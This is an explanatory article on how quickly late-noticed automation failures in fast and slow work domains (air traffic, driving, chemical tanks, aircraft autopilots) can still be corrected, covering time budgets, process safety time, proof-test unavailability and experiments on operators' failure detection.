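# Fast and slow work domains: when a late-noticed automation failure can still be put right

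## Automated work and the people who supervise it

In aviation, power generation, oil refining and, increasingly, driving, automatic equipment handles moment-to-moment control while people supervise it and step in when something goes wrong. This works only if they notice the problem, and they often notice late. The harm from a late response depends a good deal on the process being controlled, because some processes cause harm within seconds of a failure and others take hours or days.

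Two invented cases show the range from fast to slow work. In the first, an air traffic controller is working a busy sector with conflict-detection software, which projects each aircraft's path and warns of any pair that will come too close. The software gives no warning about two airliners at the same altitude, 20 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other at 8 nautical miles a minute each. The gap is closing at 16 miles a minute, so the aircraft will breach a five-mile separation limit in 56 seconds and meet after 75.

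At a chemical works, a level controller is filling a storage tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres. The level gauge has stuck at 60 per cent, so the controller leaves the inlet valve open and liquid keeps entering at 100 cubic metres an hour. The tank would overflow four hours after the gauge stuck. An operator who checks the tank after three hours finds it much too full and closes the valve by hand, and the plant loses some production time.

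A work domain is the process or situation under control, as distinct from the equipment and people controlling it. In these cases, the work domains are the traffic in the sector and the liquid in the tank. Each case involves an automation failure, which here means that the automation does not do what the situation needs. A part may have broken, a sensor may have supplied a false value, or conditions may have arisen that the logic's designers never planned for. The failure is undetected until a person or a protective system picks it up.

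The tank also has a safe state, in which people can leave the process alone without harm. With the inlet shut, the liquid stays where it is. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so the air traffic controller has to resolve the conflict while both aircraft keep moving.

### Supervisory control

Engineers and psychologists call this kind of work supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US National Research Council workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) defined it as work in which people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. To do this, the computer measures the process, compares the measurement with a target, acts on the difference and measures again. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*,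 gives the example of a blast furnace, where the operator chooses the temperature and automatic loops supply the energy needed to reach it.

Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists the supervisor's tasks as planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. The order matters for undetected failures because supervisors cannot diagnose or correct a problem until they notice it.

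According to *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974), most early research on human control dealt with fast tasks such as flying and driving, where people make continuous movements and the limits of the human motor system largely determine how well they perform. Slow industrial processes had received less attention, although they are usually complex, with many variables whose interactions people may understand poorly. Physical speed rarely limits performance in this work. In *Process industries versus discrete processing*, a literature review, Müller and Oehm (2018) cite a figure of five or six control actions an hour for operators of continuous plants, each taking between one and four minutes. The rest of the job is mostly searching for information and working out what it means, because the same alarm can signal a critical condition in normal running and nothing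 during maintenance.

### Three kinds of automation failure

Researchers have disagreed about what counts as an automation failure. A narrow definition covers only faults inside the automatic equipment, while a very broad one includes almost any misunderstanding by the user. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2023) argued that both extremes weaken predictions of how people perform when automation fails. They reviewed three aviation safety events that did not fit the narrow definition, then proposed a taxonomy with three main categories.

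*Elementary automation failures* are isolated component failures that cause the loss of a function. For example, the motor that moves a valve burns out, or a controller loses power.

*Systemic automation failures* arise from interactions between equipment, logic and functions. The best-known recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, a false sensor reading made the angle appear too high, and the software pushed the nose down as designed.

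*Breakdowns of human-automation interaction* come from a mismatch between the design and the people using it. Mode confusion is one example. An autopilot has many modes and switches between some of them on its own, under complicated conditions, so a pilot may believe the autopilot is holding one target when it is pursuing another.

Slips by people and organisations form a category separate from these three. The boundaries are debatable, and van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a different division, based on how people and automation interact. However, they give a practical reason to define automation failure widely. To the operator, any fault that removes the automation's support or makes it behave wrongly is an automation failure, even if it lies in a sensor that an engineer may not count as part of the automation.

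Systemic failures deserve particular attention because they are so often silent. In the invented tank, for example, the gauge is stuck, but the controller works and would pass any test of its own circuits. The operator's screen shows a steady 60 per cent, and the high-level alarm will not sound if it uses the same gauge. Data checks do not always catch such failures. On Qantas flight 72, according to van Paassen and colleagues, some data were sent under the wrong label, and the resulting errors were too brief for the validation checks to catch.

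Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a controller corrects drift in the variables it regulates, so a developing failure may produce no visible trend until it is beyond control. For instance, the level in a slowly leaking vessel stays normal as long as an automatic feed can replace what leaks out. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor for unusual movements in the variables as well as correct them.

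A failure can be silent in this sense even while alarms are sounding. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor set off a stream of alarms and instrument errors, and the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when MCAS began to act. Their instruments did not show the value MCAS was using.

### When late is the same as never

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of research on how people monitor automatic systems, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) observed that under strong time pressure a delayed response is equivalent to a miss. An air traffic controller who spots the invented conflict after 80 seconds has detected it by an experimenter's measure, but too late to prevent anything.

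The converse for slow processes would be that a delayed response usually still succeeds. Someone finds the failure hours after it began, stops or corrects the process, and the only consequence is a shutdown and a restart. This is plausible, and the tank example seems to support it, but it does not follow from the remark about time pressure. A slow process gives the supervisor longer to notice a failure, but whether the supervisor notices in that time depends on how often people look and whether the failure is visible. An operator who inspects the tank once in an eight-hour shift may well arrive after the overflow, and at five hours 100 cubic metres of liquid are already on the ground.

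Even in a slow process, putting a late-noticed failure right depends on people being able and willing to stop the process. Kluge notes that taking a plant offline protects safety, but the company loses production while the plant is idle and then pays for an expensive start-up, which in petrochemicals can take many hours or even days. An operator with an ambiguous reading therefore has a reason to wait for a clearer one, which uses up time available for correcting the failure.

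### What makes a domain fast or slow

In a fast domain, an uncorrected failure typically does harm within seconds, while in a slow domain the harm takes minutes to days. The difference comes largely from physical quantities that engineers can often estimate in advance.

The time available to correct a failure depends partly on how far the process is from a limit. If a failure pushes a variable steadily in one direction, the time before it reaches the limit is the remaining distance divided by the rate of change. Suppose the gauge sticks on a 1,000 cubic metre tank that has 400 cubic metres of free space and is gaining 100 an hour. The tank will be full in four hours. If the gauge sticks when the tank is already 95 per cent full, it will be full in 30 minutes.

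A system's inertia determines how quickly a fault pushes it towards a limit. If a faulty heater adds 100 kilowatts to a vessel holding 10 tonnes of water, the temperature rises by about 8.6 degrees Celsius an hour and takes more than two hours to reach a limit 20 degrees away. With one tonne of water, the temperature rises ten times faster and reaches the limit in 14 minutes.

Stored energy and material can also make a failure harder to correct. A large mass of hot liquid warms slowly, but it also cools slowly, and closing a valve doesn't remove the heat or chemicals already inside. Once a vessel bursts or a reaction runs away, the stored energy can come out very quickly.

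Feedback delay is the time between an action and its visible effect. Kluge notes that in process plants, a control action may have no visible effect for seconds or minutes. The operator must either wait to see whether the correction worked or correct further and risk overshooting.

Müller and Oehm show how these properties combine in practice by comparing the process industries, such as chemicals, refining and power generation, with discrete processing. Discrete processing plants make and pack separate items, such as biscuits or yoghurt cups, at high speed.

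| | Process industries | Discrete processing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the process | Low | Very high |
| Feedback on an action | Often late | Immediate |
| Pausing the process | Impossible in most cases | Possible |
| Effect of a fault on the product | Possible loss of all of it | Loss of some units |
| Consequences of faults | Economic and safety-related | Mostly economic |

Engineers keep the process industries slow on purpose, because exchanging energy takes time and many of the processes become unstable or inefficient when they run fast. Packaging lines, by contrast, run extremely fast. One confectionery plant makes 138,000 pieces an hour, and a slicing blade touches each potato for a few milliseconds. If a worker increases the feed rate of a bread slicer, the next slice is thicker.

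A packaging line runs faster than a chemical plant, but its errors are easier to put right. Operators can stop the machine at any time, throw away the spoiled items and start again. This matters because faults can be frequent: one study of dairy packaging recorded one every four and a half minutes on average during the early life of the machines. A chemical plant is slow, but its process keeps changing even when nobody intervenes, and an error can ruin a whole batch. Müller and Oehm therefore conclude that purely reactive control would be inadequate in the process industries, because the delays mean that reactions would often come too late. Operators have to anticipate problems. For example, they use the pressure difference across a filter to estimate when it will need cleaning, rather than waiting for the alarm.

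Even in a slow process, a late response may not put a failure right if the effects are slow to show and hard to undo. The comparison between fast and slow domains is best supported on the technical side, where it rests on published engineering work. But Müller and Oehm based much of their account of operators in discrete processing on informal observation and conversations with experts, and they call it somewhat speculative.

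How quickly a failure unfolds also depends on the particular failure and the state of the process, not just on the industry. Bainbridge expressly contrasts a pressurised water reactor, where a failure can unfold within a few seconds, with an aircraft. A nuclear plant may take days to start up, yet Kluge reports that a severe failure in one can change the status of 500 warning indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two. But a slow fuel leak in an aircraft may leave the crew most of an hour to respond.

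A single failure can also change speed. In van Paassen and colleagues' reconstruction of the two 737 MAX crashes, the sensor indicated a dangerously high angle of attack from the start of each flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. The false reading set off alarms, but MCAS did not act on it until the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. Someone who was watching the signal and knew how aircraft fly could have worked out during the climb that the sensor was faulty, because a plane that close to stalling would not keep climbing normally. The failure was slow while it produced only alarms and wrong readings, and it became fast when MCAS began to push the nose down.

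### The work that automation leaves behind

Who deals with a failure matters as much as how long it takes, and Bainbridge's paper remains the standard account of why the human supervisor is poorly placed to do so. Designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks, including handling abnormal situations, which is the hardest part of the job.

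Automation meanwhile erodes the abilities operators need in those situations. Physical skills fade without use, particularly judging how much to adjust and when, so a formerly expert operator who takes over by hand may make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations would not have.

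Bainbridge found it ironic that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and industrial experience, and ran no experiment on how often supervisors fail at monitoring.

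Bainbridge's proposed remedies depend on how fast the process moves. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. At intermediate speeds, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they can perform them without thinking.

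Even several minutes may be less time than a supervisor needs. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has been leaving the work to the automation doesn't have that feel for the process when the automation fails. If the failure requires immediate action, the supervisor has to act on very little information. Decisions that depend on the wider state of the plant have to wait until the supervisor has had time to check it and think.

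## The time budget for catching a failure

Two lengths of time decide whether anyone can still put a failure right. The time available runs from the start of the failure to the harm it will cause if nobody acts. The time required covers everything that has to happen to prevent that harm:

time required = detection delay + diagnosis + decision + action + process response

Detection delay is the time from the start of the failure until a person or a device notices it. The supervisor then has to work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out, and the process needs time to react. Together, these make up the time required. The time margin is the time available minus the time required. If the margin is negative, even a well-chosen correction comes too late. A minute saved at any of these stages adds a minute to the margin.

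### A car and a tank

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) and its driving automation fails to register a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead. If nobody acts, the car hits the obstacle in 4 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56 metres to stop. That leaves 64 metres, or 2.1 seconds, for the driver to notice the problem, understand it, decide to brake and get the brakes working.

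The 2.1-second mark is the point of no return, the last moment when acting still prevents the harm. If the brakes come on one second later, the car has 26 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 22 metres a second.

The process response takes from the budget only the head start that the action needs over the harm. In this case that is 1.9 of the 4 seconds, even though the car takes 3.75 seconds to stop. The head start is shorter than the stopping time because braking also slows the car's approach to the obstacle, which delays the harm.

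Suppose the gauge on the 1,000 cubic metre tank sticks at 40 per cent this time. The tank has 600 cubic metres free and gains 100 an hour, so it will overflow after six hours. An operator needs 10 minutes to reach the inlet valve and close it, and the flow then stops at once, so the point of no return comes 5 hours and 50 minutes after the gauge sticks. Almost the whole budget is available for detection, whereas in the car the process response alone uses nearly half.

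### Process safety time

Engineers in chemicals and refining call the time available to catch a failure the process safety time. IEC 61511, an international standard for protective systems in these industries, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the protective function does not operate. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that this time depends only on the process, so better alarms or quicker operators cannot lengthen it. Protective action must finish early enough to allow for lags, such as the time a vessel takes to cool.

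Definitions of process safety time differ on when it ends. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, an entry from an engineering users' association, cites a definition from part 2 of a related standard, IEC 61508, that ends at the hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes part 4 of the same standard, where the period ends at the time by which the action has to be complete. For the tank, both definitions give six hours. For the car, if the action is applying the brakes, the first gives 4 seconds and the second 2.1 seconds, so a driver allowed 4 seconds could brake too late to prevent the crash.

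An alarm or trip that activates only at a threshold uses up part of the process safety time before anyone can respond. A table in the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) splits the total into the time to reach the trip point and the time left for the trip to work. Suppose the tank has a separate alarm that sounds at 90 per cent full. The level reaches that point after five hours, which leaves the operator an hour, including the 10 minutes it takes to close the valve. If the alarm sounds at 98 per cent instead, 12 minutes remain, and the operator has only two minutes to diagnose the problem and decide what to do.

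### When the times are uncertain

People take different amounts of time to do the same task, and how fast a failure develops depends on the state of the plant. Analysts often use a single figure for each of these times, but Jefferson, Coles, Baweja and colleagues warned in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) that this can hide the risk from slow crews and unfavourable conditions.

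The alternative is to treat both times as probability distributions. A 2022 manual, the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, sets out how analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do this for operators of nuclear plants. The chance of being late is

P(late) = P(time required > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt

where F(t) is the chance that the crew finishes within time t, and f(t) is the probability density of the time available. For every possible length of the time available, the formula takes the chance that the crew needs longer, weights it by how likely that length is, and adds up the results.

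The NRC measures time available from when operators acknowledge the cue to act, such as an alarm. It therefore subtracts the detection delay from the time available instead of adding it to the time required. The margin is the same either way, but an NRC figure for time available will be shorter than the process safety time for the same failure. The NRC also includes the process response in the time required. If operators have to cool a reactor and lower its pressure, the time required runs until the plant reaches its target condition, typically long after they start the cooldown.

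In the manual's worked example, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. Although the medians are 10 minutes apart, the chance of a crew being late depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution for time available.

| Time available | Chance of being late |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
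| Lognormal or gamma distribution | 0.29% |
| Normal distribution | 0.59% |
| Weibull distribution | 2.5% |

The highest figure is almost 200 times the lowest, mainly because the shapes give different weight to unusually short times. The crews in the example also differ very little from one another. Their 95th percentile time is 1.2 times the median, whereas the NRC manual reports a ratio of about 1.6 from data on control-room actions. With that ratio, a crew with a median time of 20 minutes has a 7 per cent chance of needing more than 30.

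In *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, Chang (2024) reported ratios of up to six, with the greatest uncertainty for short actions, and suggested two as a reasonable bound for long ones. A ratio of two would make the same crew late 17 per cent of the time. Slow work therefore seems to have another advantage besides longer deadlines, because the time people need is more predictable relative to its length. There is less evidence for work outside the control room, and very little on how the time available varies. Chang recommends using fixed values for the time available until better guidance exists, although according to the NRC manual these underestimate the chance of being late. The formula also treats the two times as independent, so it does not account for operators changing the time available, for instance by adjusting the flow of water to a steam generator.

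A crew with enough time can still respond incorrectly. The NRC method gives the overall chance of failure as 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pt is the chance of being late and Pc is the chance of getting the response wrong despite having enough time. A longer deadline brings Pt closer to zero, but it reduces Pc only if the crew can discover its mistake and undo it. Analysts may give credit for such a recovery if the situation still allows the crew to go back and do the task correctly, signs of the mistake appear early enough, and someone is responsible for watching for them.

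### How often to look

Suppose people check a process at regular intervals of length τ, and a failure is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks. The detection delay is then equally likely to be anything from zero to τ, so it averages τ/2.

But the average can mislead. Let W be the longest detection delay that still leaves time for the rest of the response. A check always comes in time if τ is no longer than W; otherwise, it comes too late with probability 1 − W/τ.

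For the tank, W is 5 hours and 50 minutes. Rounds every two hours always catch the failure, with at least 3 hours and 50 minutes to spare. With rounds every eight hours, the average delay is four hours, well inside the limit, but 27 per cent of failures reach the point of no return before anyone arrives.

These figures assume that operators notice the fault on every round. If they miss it on one round in ten, and each round is an independent chance, about 0.2 per cent of failures are caught too late with two-hour rounds and 34 per cent with eight-hour rounds. More frequent rounds shorten the wait and give operators more chances to notice the fault. But the rounds are unlikely to be independent. An operator who reads the same stuck gauge on every round will miss the failure every time, and the NRC manual warns that no two opportunities to correct an error are truly independent.

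### Protection that has failed unnoticed

Plants often back up their operators with protective devices. Lundteigen and Rausand's reliability lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank with a separate level sensor, logic unit and valve to prevent overfilling. Such a device may do nothing for years, so it can fail without any visible effect. The failure does no harm until the tank starts to overfill, so technicians have until then to find it.

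Suppose the device fails at a constant rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of τ. At time t after a test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises in nearly a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. Its average is

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The result is both the average chance that the device will not work when needed and the average fraction of time it is out of action. For a device with two dangerous failures per million hours and a yearly test, λτ/2 is 0.9 per cent, or 77 hours a year. That figure is an average over many years. The device will pass about 56 yearly tests on average before failing one, and will by then have been out of action for about six months. If the tank's ordinary level control fails once in ten years, the tank will overfill with no working protection about once in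 1,100 years.

The formula is a good approximation only when λτ is small. At λτ = 0.1, it gives 5 per cent and the exact average is 4.8 per cent. At λτ = 1, it gives 50 per cent and the exact average is 37 per cent. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that repairs should be short compared with the test interval and that the process should need the device at most once a year and no more than twice as often as it is tested. As a rule of thumb, the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be well below one. Otherwise a real emergency may reveal the fault before a test does.

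Long repairs matter only if the process keeps running without protection. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve in a subsea well, which takes a month to repair because the operator has to hire a rig. With the failure rate they use and a six-month test interval, hidden failures make the valve unavailable 1.8 per cent of the time, and repairs add another 0.6 per cent. If the operator puts the well in a safe state during the repair, the repair adds nothing to that total.

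The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting a process to test its protection may be impractical or dangerous. In HSE's example, a valve that fails 0.016 times a year and gets a full test every four years is unavailable 3.2 per cent of the time. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals some kinds of failure and cuts the figure to 1.5 per cent. Doing so every hour would still leave it at 1.4 per cent, because only the full test reveals the remaining faults.

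A second device in parallel greatly reduces unavailability if the two fail independently. *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives an average unavailability of (λτ)²/3 for two identical devices that are tested together. This is worse than the (λτ)²/4 from multiplying the two averages, because both devices are most likely to be out of action late in the interval between tests. Shared causes, such as a mistake in calibrating both devices, can matter much more. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a system that needs two of its three devices to function, if 10 per cent of failures have a shared cause, those failures account for about 87 per cent of the unavailability.

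### What lateness costs

A graph of loss against the time of correction can take several shapes, depending on the process. For a collision, the graph is roughly a step, with zero loss up to the point of no return and then a jump. The NRC's time model also uses a step, since in Chang's account the action is "no longer beneficial" once the available time has run out.

This is a simplification even for the car. Braking a tenth of a second too late means hitting the obstacle at 7 metres a second. The impact speed rises to 22 metres a second if braking is a full second late, and to 30 with no braking. The impact energy grows in proportion to the delay until the car hits at full speed, so braking late is still well worth doing.

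Losses from off-specification product follow a ramp, growing steadily until someone catches the failure. Suppose a faulty blending controller spoils 10 tonnes of product an hour, at a loss of $200 a tonne. Each hour of delay then costs $2,000. Checking every eight hours leads to an average loss of $8,000 per failure, and checking every two hours reduces it to $2,000.

On a ramp, the average detection delay is what matters, but near a step the occasional very long delay causes the damage. One monitor might always notice a failure after three hours, while another notices after one hour nine times in ten and after 21 hours the tenth time. Both average three hours, so with the faulty blender they lose the same amount on average. The first monitor never lets the tank overflow, but the second does one time in ten.

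In many slow processes, the losses from a failure rise in steps. Suppose a cooling system starts to fail and the plant first loses $5,000 of output. After four hours, the temperature reaches a limit and an automatic trip shuts the plant down, which costs $200,000 in lost production and restarting. If the trip does not work, the failure causes $20 million of equipment damage two hours later.

If this trip has the 0.9 per cent unavailability calculated above, a failure that nobody notices in the first four hours ends in a shutdown more than 99 times in 100. However, the expected loss includes about $198,000 from shutdowns and $175,000 from damage, so the rare case in which the trip fails contributes nearly half. If the trip shares the controller's faulty sensor, the process can go from lost output to damage without a shutdown.

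### Giving the response to a person or a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed deciding whether a person or an automatic system should respond to a failure by comparing the expected value of each. The comparison uses the probability that a failure is present, the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, and the benefits and harms of correct and incorrect decisions.

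If correct decisions cost nothing, the comparison reduces to the expected cost of errors:

expected cost = p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × a × (cost of a false alarm)

p is the probability that a failure is present, m is the miss rate and a is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a failure is present on one occasion in 1,000 and missing it costs $1 million. The operator misses 20 per cent of failures and shuts the plant down needlessly on 0.1 per cent of normal occasions. The machine misses 1 per cent of failures but shuts the plant down needlessly on 2 per cent of normal occasions.

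| Cost of a needless shutdown | Expected cost with the operator | Expected cost with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $201 | $30 |
| $10,000 | $210 | $210 |
| $50,000 | $250 | $1,009 |

The machine is much better than the operator at finding failures, but most occasions are normal, so its false alarms add up. The machine should respond when shutting down is cheap, but the operator may be the better choice when restarting is expensive, even though the operator misses one failure in five.

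This test measures how accurate decisions are, not how long they take. One way to include time is to count a correct but late response as a miss. If the operator in the example is late for a quarter of the failures noticed, the effective miss rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent. With a $10,000 shutdown, the operator's expected cost rises from $210 to $410, and the machine now has the advantage.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an expected-loss analysis of what a pilot should do when an engine fails while the aircraft is accelerating along the runway. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should abandon the take-off. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The pilot may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. If the pilot hesitates, the aircraft may reach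 V1, and stopping may then be dangerous.

Inagaki's model allows for false engine alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or cannot tell whether an alert is genuine, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to an engine failure. By comparing expected losses, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority over the decision. The pilot should have it well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the circumstances. The proof holds under the model's assumptions, and the speed at which authority should pass to the computer depends on the error rates and losses an analyst enters.

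Inagaki also considered how to shorten the time the pilot needs. A display that reads "Go" or "Abort" spares the pilot from working out what an "Engine failure" message means at the current speed. In an earlier paper on the same decision, Inagaki used a probability model and concluded that conventional warnings are ineffective at reducing accidents in abandoned take-offs. But in an experiment with Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and computer did.

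Some combat aircraft use a similar arrangement to avoid hitting the ground. The computer warns the pilot to pull up and takes over only if the pilot does not respond in time. This leaves the pilot in control for as long as they have time to act.

A limited time to object can also be useful in slower work. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of the response to a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. It compared automation that waited for the operator's approval, automation that gave the operator a limited time to veto its action, and automation that acted and then informed the operator. The version with a veto had the shortest expected completion time, while the version that acted first put the least mental load on the operator.

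## Why automation failures go unnoticed

How long a failure goes unnoticed depends on how often someone looks where it shows and whether what they see looks wrong. Psychologists have studied both since the 1960s, mostly in aircraft simulators and laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In the best-known experiment on missed automation failures, from 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. The volunteers steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Their third job was to catch the malfunctions that the system missed. They caught 33 per cent of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low.

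Volunteers who had only the engine gauges to watch caught nearly all of the failures, so the misses came from how people divided their attention between tasks, not from difficulty in seeing the failures. People apparently had little reason to keep checking a system that behaved the same way throughout.

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research for the American research organisation MITRE, gives similar figures from later work by Parasuraman's group. People who monitored the engine without automation detected 70 per cent of malfunctions, while those with automation detected fewer than 40 per cent. Experienced pilots did better with the automation than other participants, but still detected fewer than 60 per cent.

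These volunteers met several failures in a session, whereas a plant controller may run for years without one. Molloy and Parasuraman partly addressed this in 1996 by making the automation fail only once in 30 minutes. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing that single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. Fewer of them noticed it when it happened in the last ten minutes than when it happened in the first ten. Attention may slip further over an eight-hour shift, but the experiment was too short to test this.

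People can miss a failure even when it threatens them directly. In a driving-simulator experiment that De Waard and colleagues published in 1999, half the drivers did not detect the automation's failure and retake control. (Most later driving studies have measured how quickly people take over once something alerts them, which leaves out the detection delay.)

Alarms can shorten the delay, but false alarms have mixed effects. Gawron describes an experiment in which Kerstholt and Passenier asked 39 maritime students to diagnose disturbances, some of them false, in a simulated ship. False alarms led the students to check the automated systems more often. The students also took longer to solve the problems, partly because they worked through them one at a time. They may have detected disturbances sooner but then lost that time diagnosing them.

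### Does manual control help?

Keeping people in manual control might help if they miss failures because automation leaves them with little to do, but experiments from the 1970s gave conflicting results. Ephrath and Curry asked 15 professional pilots to land a simulated aircraft with no visibility while an autopilot controlled all, part or none of the flight path. The pilots were slower to detect failures on an axis they were flying themselves, and the only failures they missed altogether were on such an axis.

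Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in experiments at the University of Illinois. Subjects either tracked a moving target on a screen by hand or watched an autopilot track it, and had to report when the controlled system began to respond differently. They noticed the change sooner and more reliably when tracking by hand. Kessel and Wickens suspected that subjects felt the change through the joystick, but removing the stick's resistance did not make detection worse.

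Rouse suggested a way to reconcile conflicting accounts of manual control, and Gawron finds it plausible. Manual control helps people notice a failure if it gives them direct cues to the failure and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise it just adds to their workload. For example, tracking a target is easy, but landing blind takes most of a pilot's attention.

On this reasoning, manual control would help operators detect failures less in a slow plant than in a tracking task, because an operator who acts only a few times an hour gets few direct cues that the process is responding oddly. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

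### Sudden failures and slow drifts

Whether people notice a failure depends on the strength of the signal as well as the attention they pay to it. Gai and Curry introduced instrument errors into automatic landings and found that their two pilots noticed larger errors sooner.

In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues compared autopilot failures on final approach in a simulator. In some, the autopilot went dead, meaning it stopped controlling the aircraft without moving it. In others, it drifted, pushing the aircraft off its path at a quarter of a degree a second. Pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures but only 5 of 216 drifting ones. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to notice a drifting one. The dead autopilot was probably harder to spot because the aircraft carried on much as before until something disturbed it.

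But a drift is harder to notice than a violent movement. Beringer and Harris put 24 pilots, with 290 to 10,000 hours of flying experience, through four malfunctions in a simulator. The times below show how long pilots took to first respond to or recognize the problem.

| Malfunction | Fastest pilot | Slowest pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees a second | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
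| Trim runs away and pitches the nose down | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Nose drifts at 0.2 degrees a second | 0.3 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

Pilots responded most slowly when the attitude indicator drifted. They use this instrument to judge whether the wings and nose are level, so they had to compare it with other instruments to discover the failure.

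Noticing a failure sooner does not necessarily leave more time to correct it. At 12 degrees a second, an aircraft rolls 59 degrees in the 4.9 seconds that the slowest pilot took, while at 0.2 degrees a second, the nose moves only 15 degrees in 73.7 seconds.

A simple model shows why slow failures can keep their advantage. Suppose a failure moves a variable at a steady rate r, people notice once it has moved by D, and it does harm once it has moved by L. Then

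detection delay = D/r
time available = L/r
time left after detection = (L − D)/r

Halving the speed doubles all three. If people notice a roll at 10 degrees and the limit is 30 degrees, they have two seconds to respond at a roll rate of 10 degrees a second, and 20 seconds at 1 degree a second.

The model assumes that people respond to the size of a deviation regardless of how slowly it builds up. In practice they often notice movement, and a slow process may not visibly move. If an operator looks at an accurate level display for ten seconds while the 1,000 cubic metre tank gains 100 cubic metres an hour, the level rises by less than 0.03 per cent of the tank's capacity. To notice the problem, the operator has to remember an earlier reading or check a trend chart, and also know what the level should be by now.

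Ordinary variation can hide a slow drift too. If a temperature normally varies by 2 degrees and a faulty controller raises it by 0.1 degrees an hour, the drift takes 20 hours to grow as large as the normal variation. If automation compensates for the fault, there may be no visible drift at all. A slow domain therefore gives people more time but often a weaker cue, and the net gain depends on whether the extra time outweighs the weaker cue.

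### How often is often enough?

A missed failure does not prove that the operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued this in 2000, and *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the term "complacency" blames operators for failing to detect signals. People with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so even the best possible pattern of looking will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the operator should have looked, then show that they looked less often.

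If warnings stay on a screen for ten seconds each, an operator who has two other tasks and looks at the screen every 30 seconds will see a third of them. That would be a poor detection rate, but the operator would be complacent only if they could have looked more often without neglecting something more important.

The right checking rate depends on how fast the process changes. According to the sampling theorem in communications engineering, an observer can reconstruct a signal by taking more than two readings in each cycle of its fastest fluctuation. A gauge that can swing up and down in ten seconds therefore needs checking about every five seconds, while a vessel whose temperature takes at least four hours to rise and fall needs checking about every two hours. The vessel's operator could be checking at the right rate despite looking 1,440 times less often than the gauge's operator.

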